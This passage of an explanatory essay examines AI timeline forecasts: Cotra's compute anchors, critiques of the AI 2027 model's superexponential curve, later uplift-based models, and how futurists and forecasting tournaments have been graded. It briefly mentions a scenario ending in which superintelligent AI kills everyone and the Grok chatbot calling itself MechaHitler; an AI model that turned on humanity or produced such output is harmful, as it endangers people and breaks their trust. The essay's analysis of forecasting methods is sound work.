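Applying both growth rates to each anchor, from GPT-3's 10²³ FLOP in 2020, shows how much depends on *g*:

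| Anchor | Weight | FLOP needed | Year at 2.5× | Year at 10.7× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One human childhood and youth | 5% | 10²⁸ | 2033 | 2025 |
| Brain-like network, short horizon | 15% | 10³² | 2043 | 2029 |
| Genome | 10% | 10³³ | 2045 | 2030 |
| Brain-like network, medium horizon | 30% | 3 × 10³⁴ | 2049 | 2031 |
| Brain-like network, long horizon | 20% | 10³⁷ | 2055 | 2034 |
| All of evolution | 10% | 10⁴¹ | 2065 | 2037 |

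Most early critics attacked the anchors, and the evolutionary one does look absurd. Alexander replies that the high and low anchors cancel out, so keeping only the most plausible one barely changes the answer. He adds that the choice of horizon matters very little compared with the growth rate. Changing the growth rate does have the larger effect, moving the medium-horizon date by eighteen years. But he understates the effect of the horizon, since at the slower rate the short and long horizons give dates twelve years apart.

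Cotra based her figure for algorithmic progress mainly on a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They retrained image-recognition systems released between 2012 and 2019 until each matched AlexNet, a 2012 system. The newest needed about 44 times fewer operations than AlexNet, which means that the requirement halved every 16 months. Cotra assumed a slower rate because she reasoned that researchers could aim directly at a narrow, well-defined image benchmark, whereas nobody could yet measure progress towards transformative AI. Later research found that the measured rate varies about tenfold with the difficulty of the task. Progress is faster on hard tasks because they leave more room for improvement, so her adjustment went in the wrong direction.

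A sensitivity analysis in 2020 would have shown that this input was important. Cotra cited evidence of halving times from 13 to 36 months. In the simple equation, that range moves the medium-horizon date from 2040 to 2050. Using the measured 200% and keeping every other input the same moves it to 2035.

Cotra had warned readers that she had done very little research into algorithmic progress and had spent less time on it than on any other main component. The blogger nostalgebraist quoted this, noted that the forecast relied on one paper about image classifiers, and complained that she had spent her time on the wrong things. But even he made the point almost as an aside, and his main criticism was that the model merely repackaged Moore's law, the long-running fall in the cost of computing. That criticism turned out to matter much less than the one about algorithmic progress.

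Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had two more years of data than Cotra and correctly guessed that algorithms would improve faster than she had assumed. He also objected that she had treated the price trend and algorithmic efficiency as fixed. Her published range therefore left out uncertainty about two of the most important inputs. This helps explain why she gave, as Astral Codex Ten notes, less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical estimate.

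### Rerunning the model with measured inputs

Tom Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023) extends Cotra's model by letting AI systems speed up AI research before AGI arrives, which moved the median forecast from 2053 to 2043. John Crox reran Davidson's model in 2025 with Epoch AI's measurements and got 2030, according to Alexander, who concludes that Cotra's method was mostly sound and that the error came from two bad inputs.

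The web version of Davidson's model originally gave a date of about 2040 for AI that could automate the whole economy, and Crox's faster growth rates alone moved this to late 2034. Crox also cut the computation required for AGI from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP, because he estimated that the AI systems of 2024 could already handle about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. He admits that this estimate is hard to ground in data. The two changes together gave late 2028, and he reached an average of 2030 after considering several scenarios, including some in which growth slows. The 2030 date therefore depends on a guess about automation as well as on measured growth.

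No outcome has confirmed the 2030 date either. Alexander says it matches "the current vibes", meaning what other forecasters now believe. Cotra's definition of transformative AI also requires the world economy to grow by 20% to 30% a year, about ten times its present rate, and at least one defender still considers a median of about 2050 reasonable under that definition. The measurements show that she underestimated the growth of effective compute, but not when transformative AI will arrive.

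One critic replied to Alexander in 2026 that the method had been unsound all along. Rough estimates work when every factor is roughly right. If someone multiplies five numbers, each too high or too low by a factor of two, the errors partly cancel and the product is typically off by a factor of four to five. But if one of the numbers has no connection with reality, the product has none either. Averaging several anchors helps only if the process that produced them is reliable, and the critic took the nematodes as a sign that it was not.

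Alexander's point that the extremes cancel did not reassure him. He imagined an economist who forecasts 2.5% growth, with a range that allows for the return of Christ at one end and gifts of alien technology at the other. Those extremes also cancel, but a prime minister would still distrust the 2.5% figure.

The critic thought events had vindicated Yudkowsky, who had called the biological method worthless and expected some new technique to make it irrelevant. Since 2024, AI systems have improved partly by doing more computation while they answer a question, and the critic counted this as the new technique. Alexander thinks this change is too small to count. He does credit Yudkowsky with expecting AI before 2050, reasoning that either the existing methods would succeed quickly or people would find better ones.

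The objection about reliability is stronger than the one about new techniques. Faster growth brings the forecast date forward whatever the anchors are, so a corrected growth rate can produce a plausible date even if the anchors are meaningless. To support the anchors, researchers would need evidence that AI abilities rise towards human level as computation approaches the predicted amounts. Alexander thinks progress since 2020 fits the anchors well, but he relies on a subjective impression of how far AI has come.

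### A curve that reaches infinity in 45 months

*AI 2027* tells a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027 and, in one of its endings, kills everyone. Nearly a million people visited its website in the first few weeks. Its publisher, the AI Futures Project, added several research appendices. One of them forecasts when a superhuman coder will arrive, meaning an AI system that can do all the coding an AI company's best engineer does, but much faster and more cheaply. Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic were the main forecasters for that appendix.

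Their simpler method extends a trend measured by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. METR estimates a system's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The forecasters used a success rate of 80% and started from a horizon of 15 minutes. Jurkovic thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of a month and a half, and Lifland thought it would need ten years.

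The AI 2027 forecasters gave roughly 40% of their probability to exponential growth, in which the horizon doubles at regular intervals, and about 40% to what they called superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. They described the superexponential curve in words but did not print its equation. The pseudonymous physicist titotal worked out the equation in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*.

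Let the first doubling take *T*₀ months and let each later one be shorter by a fraction *α*. The time needed for *n* doublings is

$$T_0 + T_0(1-\alpha) + \dots + T_0(1-\alpha)^{n-1} = \frac{T_0}{\alpha}\left[1-(1-\alpha)^n\right]$$

With the forecasters' central values, *T*₀ = 4.5 and *α* = 0.1, this is 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ). Ten doublings take 29 months and twenty take 40. As *n* grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so the total approaches 45 months and never passes it. Infinitely many doublings fit into 4.5/0.1 = 45 months. Written as a function of time, the horizon is

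$$H(t) = H_0\left(1-\frac{\alpha t}{T_0}\right)^{\ln 2/\ln(1-\alpha)}$$

where *H*₀ is the starting horizon. The exponent is about −6.6, so when the bracket reaches zero at 45 months the formula divides by zero. For 2030 it gives a complex number, which has no meaning as a length of time.

The starting horizon does not appear in *T*₀/*α*, so it has no effect on when the curve becomes infinite. At 2,000 working hours a year, the curve reaches Jurkovic's threshold after 29 months and Lifland's, which is 80 times as long, after 37. Starting from 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, a horizon 60 billion times shorter, would delay Jurkovic's threshold by only about 15 months. With a constant doubling time, the same change would delay it by more than 13 years.

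A Reddit user ran the full simulation, which also includes the slower curves, with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds. The most common arrival date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, though the median moved to 2035.

titotal accepts that a curve with an infinity in it can be a fair approximation over a short period, and the forecasters did stop using it at their thresholds. But such an unusual curve needs a good argument, and they offered little. They suggested that going from one-week tasks to one-year tasks might be twice as easy as going from one-hour tasks to one-week tasks, because the longer tasks need few extra skills. Each of those steps is about six doublings, and 0.9⁶ is 0.53, so the arithmetic fits. titotal doubts the claim itself. An amateur can often get through a week's job with tutorials, he says, but a year's job takes experience, and AI systems have far fewer examples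 of long tasks to learn from.

The model reaches infinity after 90 months if *α* is 5%, and after 22.5 months if it is 20%. The original simulation fixed *α* at 10% and the starting horizon at 15 minutes, but varied the first doubling time, with an 80% range of 2.5 to 9 months. Across that range, the model reaches infinity after 25 to 90 months.

### Past data and unused code

The AI 2027 model also assumes that AI speeds up AI research and applies this speed-up to every curve, so even the curve labelled exponential grows faster than an exponential. titotal ran the formula backwards and found it implied that AI progress was 66% faster at the start of the simulation than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by 3% to 30%. The forecasters had set the present speed-up at a sensible value without checking what their formula implied about the past.

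METR's 11 data points were too few to show which curve was right. titotal fitted two curves to them, each with three parameters, and found no meaningful difference in fit. Yet by 2030 one gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. He then drew six curves, each defensible with a plausible story about which data points to ignore. Their forecasts for the arrival of a superhuman coder ranged from less than a year away to never. METR's plain exponential curve reached Jurkovic's threshold in 2031 and Lifland's in 2035.

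The forecasters preferred a second, more complicated method, which starts by predicting when AI will match the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks made by METR. They fit an S-shaped curve to past scores, assuming that scores will level off at 2.0, a third above their estimate of the best human score. When titotal estimated the ceiling from the data instead, the curve showed AI scores already close to their maximum, which he did not believe either. An S-curve's ceiling is almost impossible to estimate until growth has clearly begun to slow.

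He then read the code and found that it never used the RE-Bench curve. Instead, each forecaster had entered a range of dates by hand. The fitted curve gave a range from early 2026 to early 2027, but Lifland had entered September 2025 to January 2031, and Jurkovic August 2025 to November 2026. titotal at first called the write-up false on this point, but withdrew the charge when he found the hand-entered ranges in one of its tables. He still thought readers would believe the curve had produced the dates. A graph the project had shared widely did not come from the model either. According to its caption, each doubling was 15% easier, but the model used 10%.

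### The authors' reply

Lifland replied for himself and Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project. They conceded several mistakes and awarded titotal a $500 bounty for finding them. They agreed that the widely shared graph did not represent typical runs of the model, and they dropped an argument for superexponential growth that titotal had shown to be wrong. They promised to explain that the exponential case was not really exponential and that they had adjusted the RE-Bench dates by judgement. They also called their choice of superexponential curve fairly arbitrary.

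The forecasters kept their main conclusion, that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. Lifland had already built a new version, which varied *α* and moved the medians to 2029 and 2030. It still gave a 25% to 40% chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027. He said a reader who rejected superexponential growth entirely but accepted his other choices would still get more than 10%. That answers the complaint about the infinity, but the 10% depends on several other inputs that the forecasters chose by judgement.

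Lifland and Kokotajlo argued that their model was worth publishing because it was the "least bad" one available. Publishing it showed readers where their dates came from and let other people criticise or improve it. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, had similarly called Cotra's model the best available way to make a best guess on his blog, Cold Takes. He also argued that it was meant to set bounds on the date, not pinpoint it.

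titotal has no objection to rough models as an intellectual exercise. He objects when people present them as rigorous research and others make life decisions because of them. In his field, a model needs a strong theoretical justification or a good match with existing data before anyone acts on it. He recommends plans that would work across a very wide range of AI futures.

One defender of *AI 2027* answered that such plans may not exist. Someone who expects AGI within a few years might try to influence state laws now, while someone who expects it in thirty years might spend a decade building expertise. A compromise between the two could fail whether AGI arrives soon or late. People who carry on as before are also relying on a forecast, though they usually don't state it.

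This is a good reason to act without certainty, but it doesn't make a model's output more accurate. A commenter on the authors' reply pointed out that if the result is very sensitive to the inputs and the modeller picks the inputs that feel right, he might as well draw the graph by hand. Lifland conceded that having so many free inputs was a reason to distrust the forecast, though he said the modelling had shifted both his and Kokotajlo's views. A reader should therefore treat the output mainly as the opinion of well-informed people, with the model as a check that their opinion is consistent. Publishing the equation and code was still useful, because titotal could not have found the infinity without them.

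### How the model and its dates changed in 2026

Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their dates later and then earlier again. By January 2026, Kokotajlo's median for superhuman coding had moved to late 2029 and Lifland's to early 2032, according to FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026). FutureSearch is a forecasting company whose staff had made their own, more cautious version of the original forecast. In April 2026 both men brought their dates forward by about a year and a half, mainly because METR's time horizon was now doubling about every four months rather than the five and a half they had assumed. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of how capable a system would need to be, because a new AI system, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him so much. FutureSearch's forecaster moved his own date from 2032 to 2031.

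Later in 2026 the project stopped relying on time horizons alone. The authors accepted that nobody knew which horizon would correspond to full automation of coding, and that disagreement over superexponential growth could lead to vastly different dates. They now forecast an "automated coder", a system so useful that the leading AI company would sooner lose its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. Their preferred input is uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. The simplest version of the new model assumes that uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate. If *U* is the uplift today, *U*\* the uplift that an automated coder would provide and *D* the doubling time, then

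$$\text{months to wait} = D\,\log_2\frac{U^*-1}{U-1}$$

Kokotajlo's central values are an uplift of 2 today, an uplift of 20 for an automated coder, and a doubling time of five months. With these values, the automated coder is about 21 months away. The curve does not reach infinity at any finite date, and readers can check its inputs against surveys and experiments.

But those surveys and experiments disagree. Anthropic's staff reported an average uplift of 4 in an internal survey in April 2026. A METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, but METR thought this was too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. With the other two values held fixed, the model gives a wait of 13 months for an uplift of 4, 33 months for 1.2, and 44 months for 1.04. Disagreement about the present uplift can therefore change the forecast by more than two years, and better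 experiments could soon narrow that disagreement.

The full model combines uplift with two other methods, one based on time horizons and the other on the leading AI company's revenue. Kokotajlo was struck that all three gave him nearly the same date, which made him somewhat more confident. He says he chose the inputs before working out the results. But because he chose all of them himself, the agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement between three separate teams would be. The authors acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favored inputs that confirmed their existing views, and that Lifland saw results from the simple uplift model before settling on his own inputs.

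Their dates now also assume that AI progress goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government action to slow it. Anyone who quotes a date without that condition makes the mistake that Nordmann described.

The forecasters also adjust the model's results for errors they haven't found. The earlier model gave Lifland a median of December 2028, but he forecast 2030 because he suspected unknown mistakes. He now thinks 2030 looks closer to the truth. He still adds time to the new model's dates for the same reason, though less than before. Brendan Halstead, who joined the project's forecasts in 2026, used his own inputs in the model and got a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030. He thought this was too confident and lowered it to 60%.

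## Judging forecasters by their past predictions

*AI 2027* relies on judgement for many of its model's inputs, so a reader deciding how far to trust its dates needs to know how good its forecasters' judgement is. The obvious way to assess this is to check their past predictions and those of similar forecasters.

To score a forecaster fairly, a grader should start by collecting every prediction the forecaster made. The programmer Dan Luu, who graded a group of futurists on his blog, points out that someone who makes 500 predictions and gets 20 right can advertise the 20 and become famous for his foresight. The grader should then fix the rules before checking any outcomes, because otherwise she can settle unclear cases in favour of whoever she likes. The rules should cover inventions that arrive three years late, predictions that are half right, and claims that something "may well" happen.

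Anyone grading a forecaster's skill also needs to compare his record with a baseline, such as a simple rule that predicts no change or a continuation of the current trend. The economist Bryan Caplan reports that he has won all 23 of his settled bets, but he mostly bets against people who have made extreme claims, so he wins whenever nothing dramatic happens.

Even a forecaster who beats the baseline may know nothing about the claim being judged. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) imagine someone with an excellent record of predicting elections who announces that aliens will land within a year. The election record is no reason to take the alien prediction more seriously.

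### Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

People who doubt long-range forecasts of AI often say that past thinkers were hopeless at predicting the future. Karnofsky checked this claim in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*. He asked the consultancy Arb Research to grade predictions by three science fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. They had made many predictions about technology but were famous for their stories, so choosing them did not favour people who had turned out to be right.

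Arb collected 475 files of essays, books and interviews, about a third of the three men's non-fiction, and excluded their fiction. Graders marked each prediction as right, wrong, or "ambiguous or near miss", and rated its difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (no trend to go on). Most predictions had no date, so Arb usually assigned them the average time span of the same author's dated predictions. The work took about eight weeks. Arb offered readers $5 for each spreadsheet cell they could correct.

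These results cover predictions made at least 30 years ahead. The last two columns of percentages differ only in how ambiguous cases and near misses are treated.

| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Hit rate without the third group | Hit rate if the third group counts as wrong | Difficult predictions right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% | 10 of 21 |
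| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% | 14 of 24 |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% | 1 of 17 |

Some of the predictions were strikingly accurate. In 1964 Asimov wrote that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, though a crewed expedition would be in the works, and that people would read documents on their phone screens. He also expected visitors to the 2014 World's Fair to watch ballet inside a rotating 3-D television, but no such fair took place. In 1949 Clarke expected robot explorers all over Mars by about 1983. Karnofsky found Asimov's record impressive, Clarke's fairly solid and Heinlein's bad. He thought the three together could be called mediocre but not clueless.

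He admits that he had no numerical baseline, so he relied on the difficulty ratings and his own sense of how surprising the predictions were. Asimov and Clarke both did slightly better on their difficult predictions than on their predictions as a whole, although one would expect them to do worse. With only 21 and 24 cases, this could be chance. It could also mean that graders, working half a century later, could not really tell how hard a prediction had been.

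Hindsight can also make graders too harsh. Leech, who runs Arb, says he very often smirked at a claim and then realised it had come true under another name. Some predictions are right about everything except the date. An article in Scientific American on Asimov's forecasts concluded that almost every new technology takes longer to arrive than science fiction writers imagine. Graders will count many such predictions as correct only if they ignore the dates.

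### Luu's stricter grades

Luu began with Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and read each prediction exactly as written. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor known for predicting ever-faster technological growth, scored 7%. The physicist Michio Kaku scored 3%. Patrick Dixon scored 10%, the highest score among those whose predictions were precise enough to grade.

Several people have graded Kurzweil's predictions, and his score depends heavily on the grader. Peter Diamandis, who co-founded an organisation with him, credited him with 86% and cited a list of predictions on Wikipedia. Luu checked the list and found 4 of 59 predictions right, or 7 of 62 if he included some arguable cases. One was for a voice-activated typewriter by 1985, and Luu thought that even the speech recognition of 2013 would have been hopeless for it. The correct predictions were mostly dull, such as the prediction that no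 huge economic collapse would stop growth.

Karnofsky had called Kurzweil's record something between "mediocre" and "fine". He relied partly on an exercise in which Stuart Armstrong asked volunteers on LessWrong to grade 105 of Kurzweil's predictions about 2019 on a five-point scale from true to false. About 12% of the grades were "true" and 52% were "false". Luu objected to pooling the grades because volunteers could skip questions, so predictions that more people graded counted for more. He instead averaged the grades for each prediction and found that only 3 of the 105 averages rounded to "true".

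But averaging also distorts the results, because it makes clear verdicts of either kind rarer. If three volunteers call a prediction true and two call it false, the average lands in the middle of the scale. Only 32 of the 105 averages (30%) rounded to "false", although 52% of the individual grades were "false". Luu's 3% is therefore partly a result of his method, and he concedes that there are other reasonable ways to combine the grades.

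Luu made two complaints about the science fiction writers' scores. Karnofsky left near misses out of the calculation, but Luu thinks they should count as misses. Counting the whole third group as wrong lowers Asimov's score from 44% to 35%, though this is harsher than Luu proposes because some of those cases are truly ambiguous. Luu also found items marked "unambiguously right" that he would not have graded at all. One was a prediction that people "may well" use the computer's ability to foster creativity to its fullest. Another was a string of questions about whether computers might spoil professional sport.

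Stricter grading probably doesn't explain the whole gap. To bring Asimov down to Kurzweil's 7%, a grader would have to count every doubtful case as wrong and overturn about 20 of his 23 hits. Luu accepts that the three writers would still score well above the futurists he graded if near misses counted as misses. The two exercises also covered different people and collected their predictions differently. Arb searched a third of each writer's non-fiction, while Luu graded Kurzweil from a list that someone else had compiled, which he says left out quite a few predictions.

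Luu does think that some people can predict well a decade ahead. Steve Yegge, a software engineer at Amazon and later Google, made nine predictions in 2004, mostly about the next five to ten years, and Luu scored him at 4.5 out of 9. Luu was also impressed by 1990s memos in which Microsoft executives foresaw that the web browser would become a more important platform than any operating system. These people knew their subjects in detail and criticised their own mistakes. But Luu picked them because he remembered them being right, so these examples can't show how often such expertise produces accurate predictions. Steve Ballmer, a later Microsoft chief executive, had equally good information when he said the iPhone had no chance of winning significant market share.

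Karnofsky argues that today's AI forecasts deserve more trust than Asimov's remarks because the forecasters spent thousands of hours on them, practised calibration and stated probabilities. Luu replies that stating a probability helps only if it comes from an understanding of the data, and that many of these forecasts just add a probability to an old-fashioned extrapolation. He also accuses Karnofsky of consistently interpreting the evidence in favour of his own conclusion, that AI could make this the most important century in history. The errors that titotal found in the *AI 2027* model give Luu's point some support. Karnofsky can still fairly say that a forecast about AI this important would matter a great deal even if it had only a 50% chance of being right.

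Neither set of scores is much use for judging predictions of catastrophe. Luu looked briefly at pessimists and thought they were no more accurate than the optimists. The biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, and when they didn't, he changed the text to "1970s and 1980s". Past warnings of human extinction would be an even worse test, because anyone alive to grade them will find that every warning whose date has passed was wrong.

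### The first 38 results from the XPT

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament allows a better test, because the same people who estimated the risk of extinction also gave forecasts for the next few years. The organisers recorded every forecast in advance as a number, and each question had an agreed way of settling it. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had outcomes, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports how the 169 participants did.

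Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, even on questions in the experts' own fields. Only 0.18 standard deviations separated the best group from the worst, a gap that could easily have arisen by chance. Both groups did far better than a sample of the educated public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

Individual participants did no better than an algorithm that predicted no change or one that extended the current trend. This is partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. This gave weak evidence of beating the no-change algorithm, but not of beating the trend algorithm.

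Participants badly underestimated AI. These are the average probabilities they had given to the results that AI systems actually achieved:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
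| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

A forecaster who gives an event a 2.3% chance isn't necessarily wrong when it happens. But four surprises in the same direction suggest a shared error, even allowing for the likelihood that a system good at one of these tests is good at the others.

Experts predicted faster progress than superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which made them less wrong about AI but more wrong about climate technology. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, superforecasters expected $4.50, and it cost $7.50. Experts expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the real figure was 0.01 million. The same pattern would also appear if specialists simply tended to be optimistic about their own technology, which is a reason to be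 cautious about trusting the experts over the superforecasters on AI.

The AI results also bear on only part of the dispute about extinction. The superforecasters who assessed Carlsmith's premises differed from him mainly in doubting that AI failures would end in disaster, and an AI system winning a mathematics medal doesn't show whether that doubt was justified.

The institute had hoped to use short-run accuracy to judge whose long-run estimates to believe. The correlations between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of long-term risks were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate quarter of participants did not hold a distinctive view about the risk of catastrophe.

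Forecasting skill may still matter for predictions about extinction. With only 38 questions, many of them related, luck must account for a good part of each person's score, and it would hide a real connection between skill and extinction forecasts. The participants also didn't differ much in accuracy. For now, readers can't use the results to choose between the experts' median of 3% for extinction from AI by 2100 and the superforecasters' 0.38%. The next large group of questions resolves in 2030.

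### *AI 2027*'s first year

*AI 2027* described 2025 in enough detail for its authors to grade their own predictions. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) measures the pace of real progress as a percentage of the pace in the scenario, so 100% means on schedule. For example, OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. In the scenario, the leading company was worth $500 billion by June. OpenAI reached that value in October, so the rise took about three times as long as in the scenario.

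The authors' overall figure was about 65%, which they calculated by averaging within each category first. Averaging all fifteen numerical predictions together gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Seven of the fifteen concerned computing power, which had grown mostly on schedule. The authors preferred to average by category because they regard the amount of computing power as less uncertain than what AI systems can do with it. That reason is sensible, but graders should make such choices in advance.

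Some individual results also depend on what they are measured against. METR's time horizon for coding tasks grew at 104% of the pace that the authors' original model implied for a superhuman coder in March 2027, but at 66% of the pace in the graph they had shared, which contained an error. The estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research fell behind the forecast mainly because the authors now think the early 2025 speed-up was smaller than they had assumed.

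Two other predictions can be checked without such interpretation. In the scenario, AI systems solve 85% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming tasks, by the middle of 2025. The best actual score had risen only from 72% to 74.5% by then. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion in the scenario.

The authors also judged that most of their qualitative predictions were on schedule. This is weaker evidence, and they admit that some of these predictions were already true when they published them. They had also predicted that AI systems in ordinary use would no longer cause incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, but the chatbot Grok later called itself MechaHitler. They list this as a possible counterexample and note that users had partly prompted it and that their prediction excluded behaviour that users had encouraged,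 though an outside grader might have judged it more strictly.

The authors calculated that if progress continued at 65% of the scenario's pace, the step from fully automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, they moved this to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The 2025 predictions cover the part of the scenario before AI has greatly accelerated its own development, so they don't test that step. Someone who thinks such acceleration will never happen could have made most of the same predictions.

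### A survey of forecasts for 2025

AI Digest, which publishes explanations of AI progress, collected forecasts for 2025 from 421 people. It recruited them mainly through X and its newsletter, so they were not a cross-section of experts. Half expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction. Epoch AI reviewed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, and Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, commented on the review. The graders came from much the same circle as the forecasters, but most outcomes were published figures, so the graders had little room for favouritism.

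| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research engineering) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
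| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The median forecast was closer to the outcome than a prediction of no change on every question except the last. This was better than individual forecasters did in the XPT, partly because a median is usually more accurate than the individual forecasts it summarizes and partly because these quantities were changing quickly.

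The survey also shows how forecasters can go wrong even when they follow a trend. Its starting figure for revenue was out of date because OpenAI's part of it came from August 2024. The true total at the end of that year was nearer $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew almost fivefold. Tripling the correct starting figure would have given only $19.2 billion.

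Some respondents also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. About 87% of the ranges for SWE-bench Verified contained it, but only 58% of those for revenue did. Across all seven questions, the figure was about 77%, which suggests good calibration but rests on only seven outcomes. If the AI companies had earned less, dozens of respondents would have looked better calibrated.

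People who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted the AI benchmark results about as well as people who expected them later. The second group's average score was slightly higher, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Ajeya Cotra came third out of the 421, although her 2020 model had badly underestimated the improvement in algorithms. Evidently, someone can be good at forecasting one year ahead and still make large errors in a thirty-year forecast.

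### A hundred million forecasts

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even long records on questions of every kind would not show which forecasters were right about extinction. They imagine a perfect forecaster who knows the true probability of every event and reports it. A second forecaster also knows the true probabilities but never reports less than 1%, even when the truth is one in a million. The two answer different sets of questions, and the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. How many forecasts would it take before the perfect forecaster had a 95% chance of the better average score?

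The second forecaster loses points only on events with a true probability below 1%, which make up 1% of the questions, and she loses very little on each. If the true probability is 0.2%, reporting 1% worsens her expected Brier score by (0.01 − 0.002)², or 0.000064. Call her lower limit *ε*, here 0.01, and the true probability *p*. Averaged over all questions, her expected loss under the Brier score is

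$$\int_0^{\epsilon}(\epsilon-p)^2\,dp=\frac{\epsilon^3}{3}\approx 0.0000003$$

and under the logarithmic score it is

$$\int_0^{\epsilon}\left[p\ln\frac{p}{\epsilon}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-\epsilon}\right]dp\approx\frac{\epsilon^2}{4}=0.000025$$

Luck moves the scores far more than this loss does. The random error in an average score shrinks only with the square root of the number of forecasts, so the number needed to detect the loss grows with one over the square of the loss. That number is proportional to 1/*ε*⁴ for the logarithmic score and 1/*ε*⁶ for the Brier score. With *ε* at 0.01, these are a hundred million and a trillion, the figures Narayanan and Kapoor give. They left out constant factors, which raise the numbers to about two billion and two trillion, so their argument is, if anything, stronger than they claimed.

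They conclude that nobody could detect a forecaster who systematically overestimates rare events. This is too strong, because most of the difficulty comes from how they set up the comparison. If both forecasters answer the same questions, luck largely cancels out, and about 100,000 forecasts are enough to detect the overestimation under either rule. If a grader also drops all questions about likely events, where the two forecasters agree anyway, she needs only about 1,000.

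She could also ignore the average score and check whether the low forecasts are calibrated. Suppose someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events and none of them happens. If 1% was the right probability for each event, the chance of that result was 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. With forecasts of 3%, it takes only about 100 events to reach the same figure. A reader can reasonably ask anyone who puts the risk of extinction at 3% how often the other events they gave 3% have happened.

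This check soon becomes impractical for smaller probabilities. It takes roughly 3/*p* events, none of which occur, to count against a forecast of *p*. That means about 30,000 events for a forecast of one in ten thousand, and about 15 million for David Thorstad's 0.00002%. Nobody will ever have a record that supports a number that small, so anyone who believes it must rely on the argument behind it. Sometimes there is a good basis for such an argument. For example, astronomers can estimate the risk from giant asteroids by extrapolating from thousands of observed small impacts. Narayanan and Kapoor see nothing comparable for AI.

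Narayanan and Kapoor's calculation shows that an overestimate could go unnoticed, but not that anyone has made one. They suspect overestimates for other reasons, such as the possibility that people already worried about AI are more likely to take up forecasting. They also argue that scoring rules push estimates upwards, since under the logarithmic score a forecast of 0% gets an infinite penalty if the event happens, while a forecast of 1% gets only a tiny penalty if it doesn't. But a proper scoring rule does not reward exaggeration. If a forecaster thinks the true chance is equally likely to be 1% or 0.01%, her best report under such a rule is the plain average, about 0.5%. Narayanan and Kapoor note that this can be well above what people would intuitively call her true belief.

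The Brier score does not even have this asymmetry. A forecaster who rounds every chance below 1% down to zero has the same average loss, *ε*³/3, as one who rounds up to 1%, so she would be just as hard to catch. An excellent Brier score is therefore no evidence of whether a forecaster's tiny probabilities are too high or too low.

A forecaster could be well calibrated on 300 rare events, such as coups, bank failures and earthquakes, without knowing anything about how advanced AI will behave. Narayanan and Kapoor do accept that people who have correctly predicted AI milestones are more likely to be right about the next ones, because milestones are neither unique nor rare.

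## Finding near-term events that separate rival views

Forecasters' track records mostly cover questions that have little to do with extinction. Two people who disagree about the risk of extinction by 2100 can instead look for an event in the next few years that one of them expects much more strongly than the other. If both write down their probabilities beforehand, the result gives an observer some reason to favour one view.

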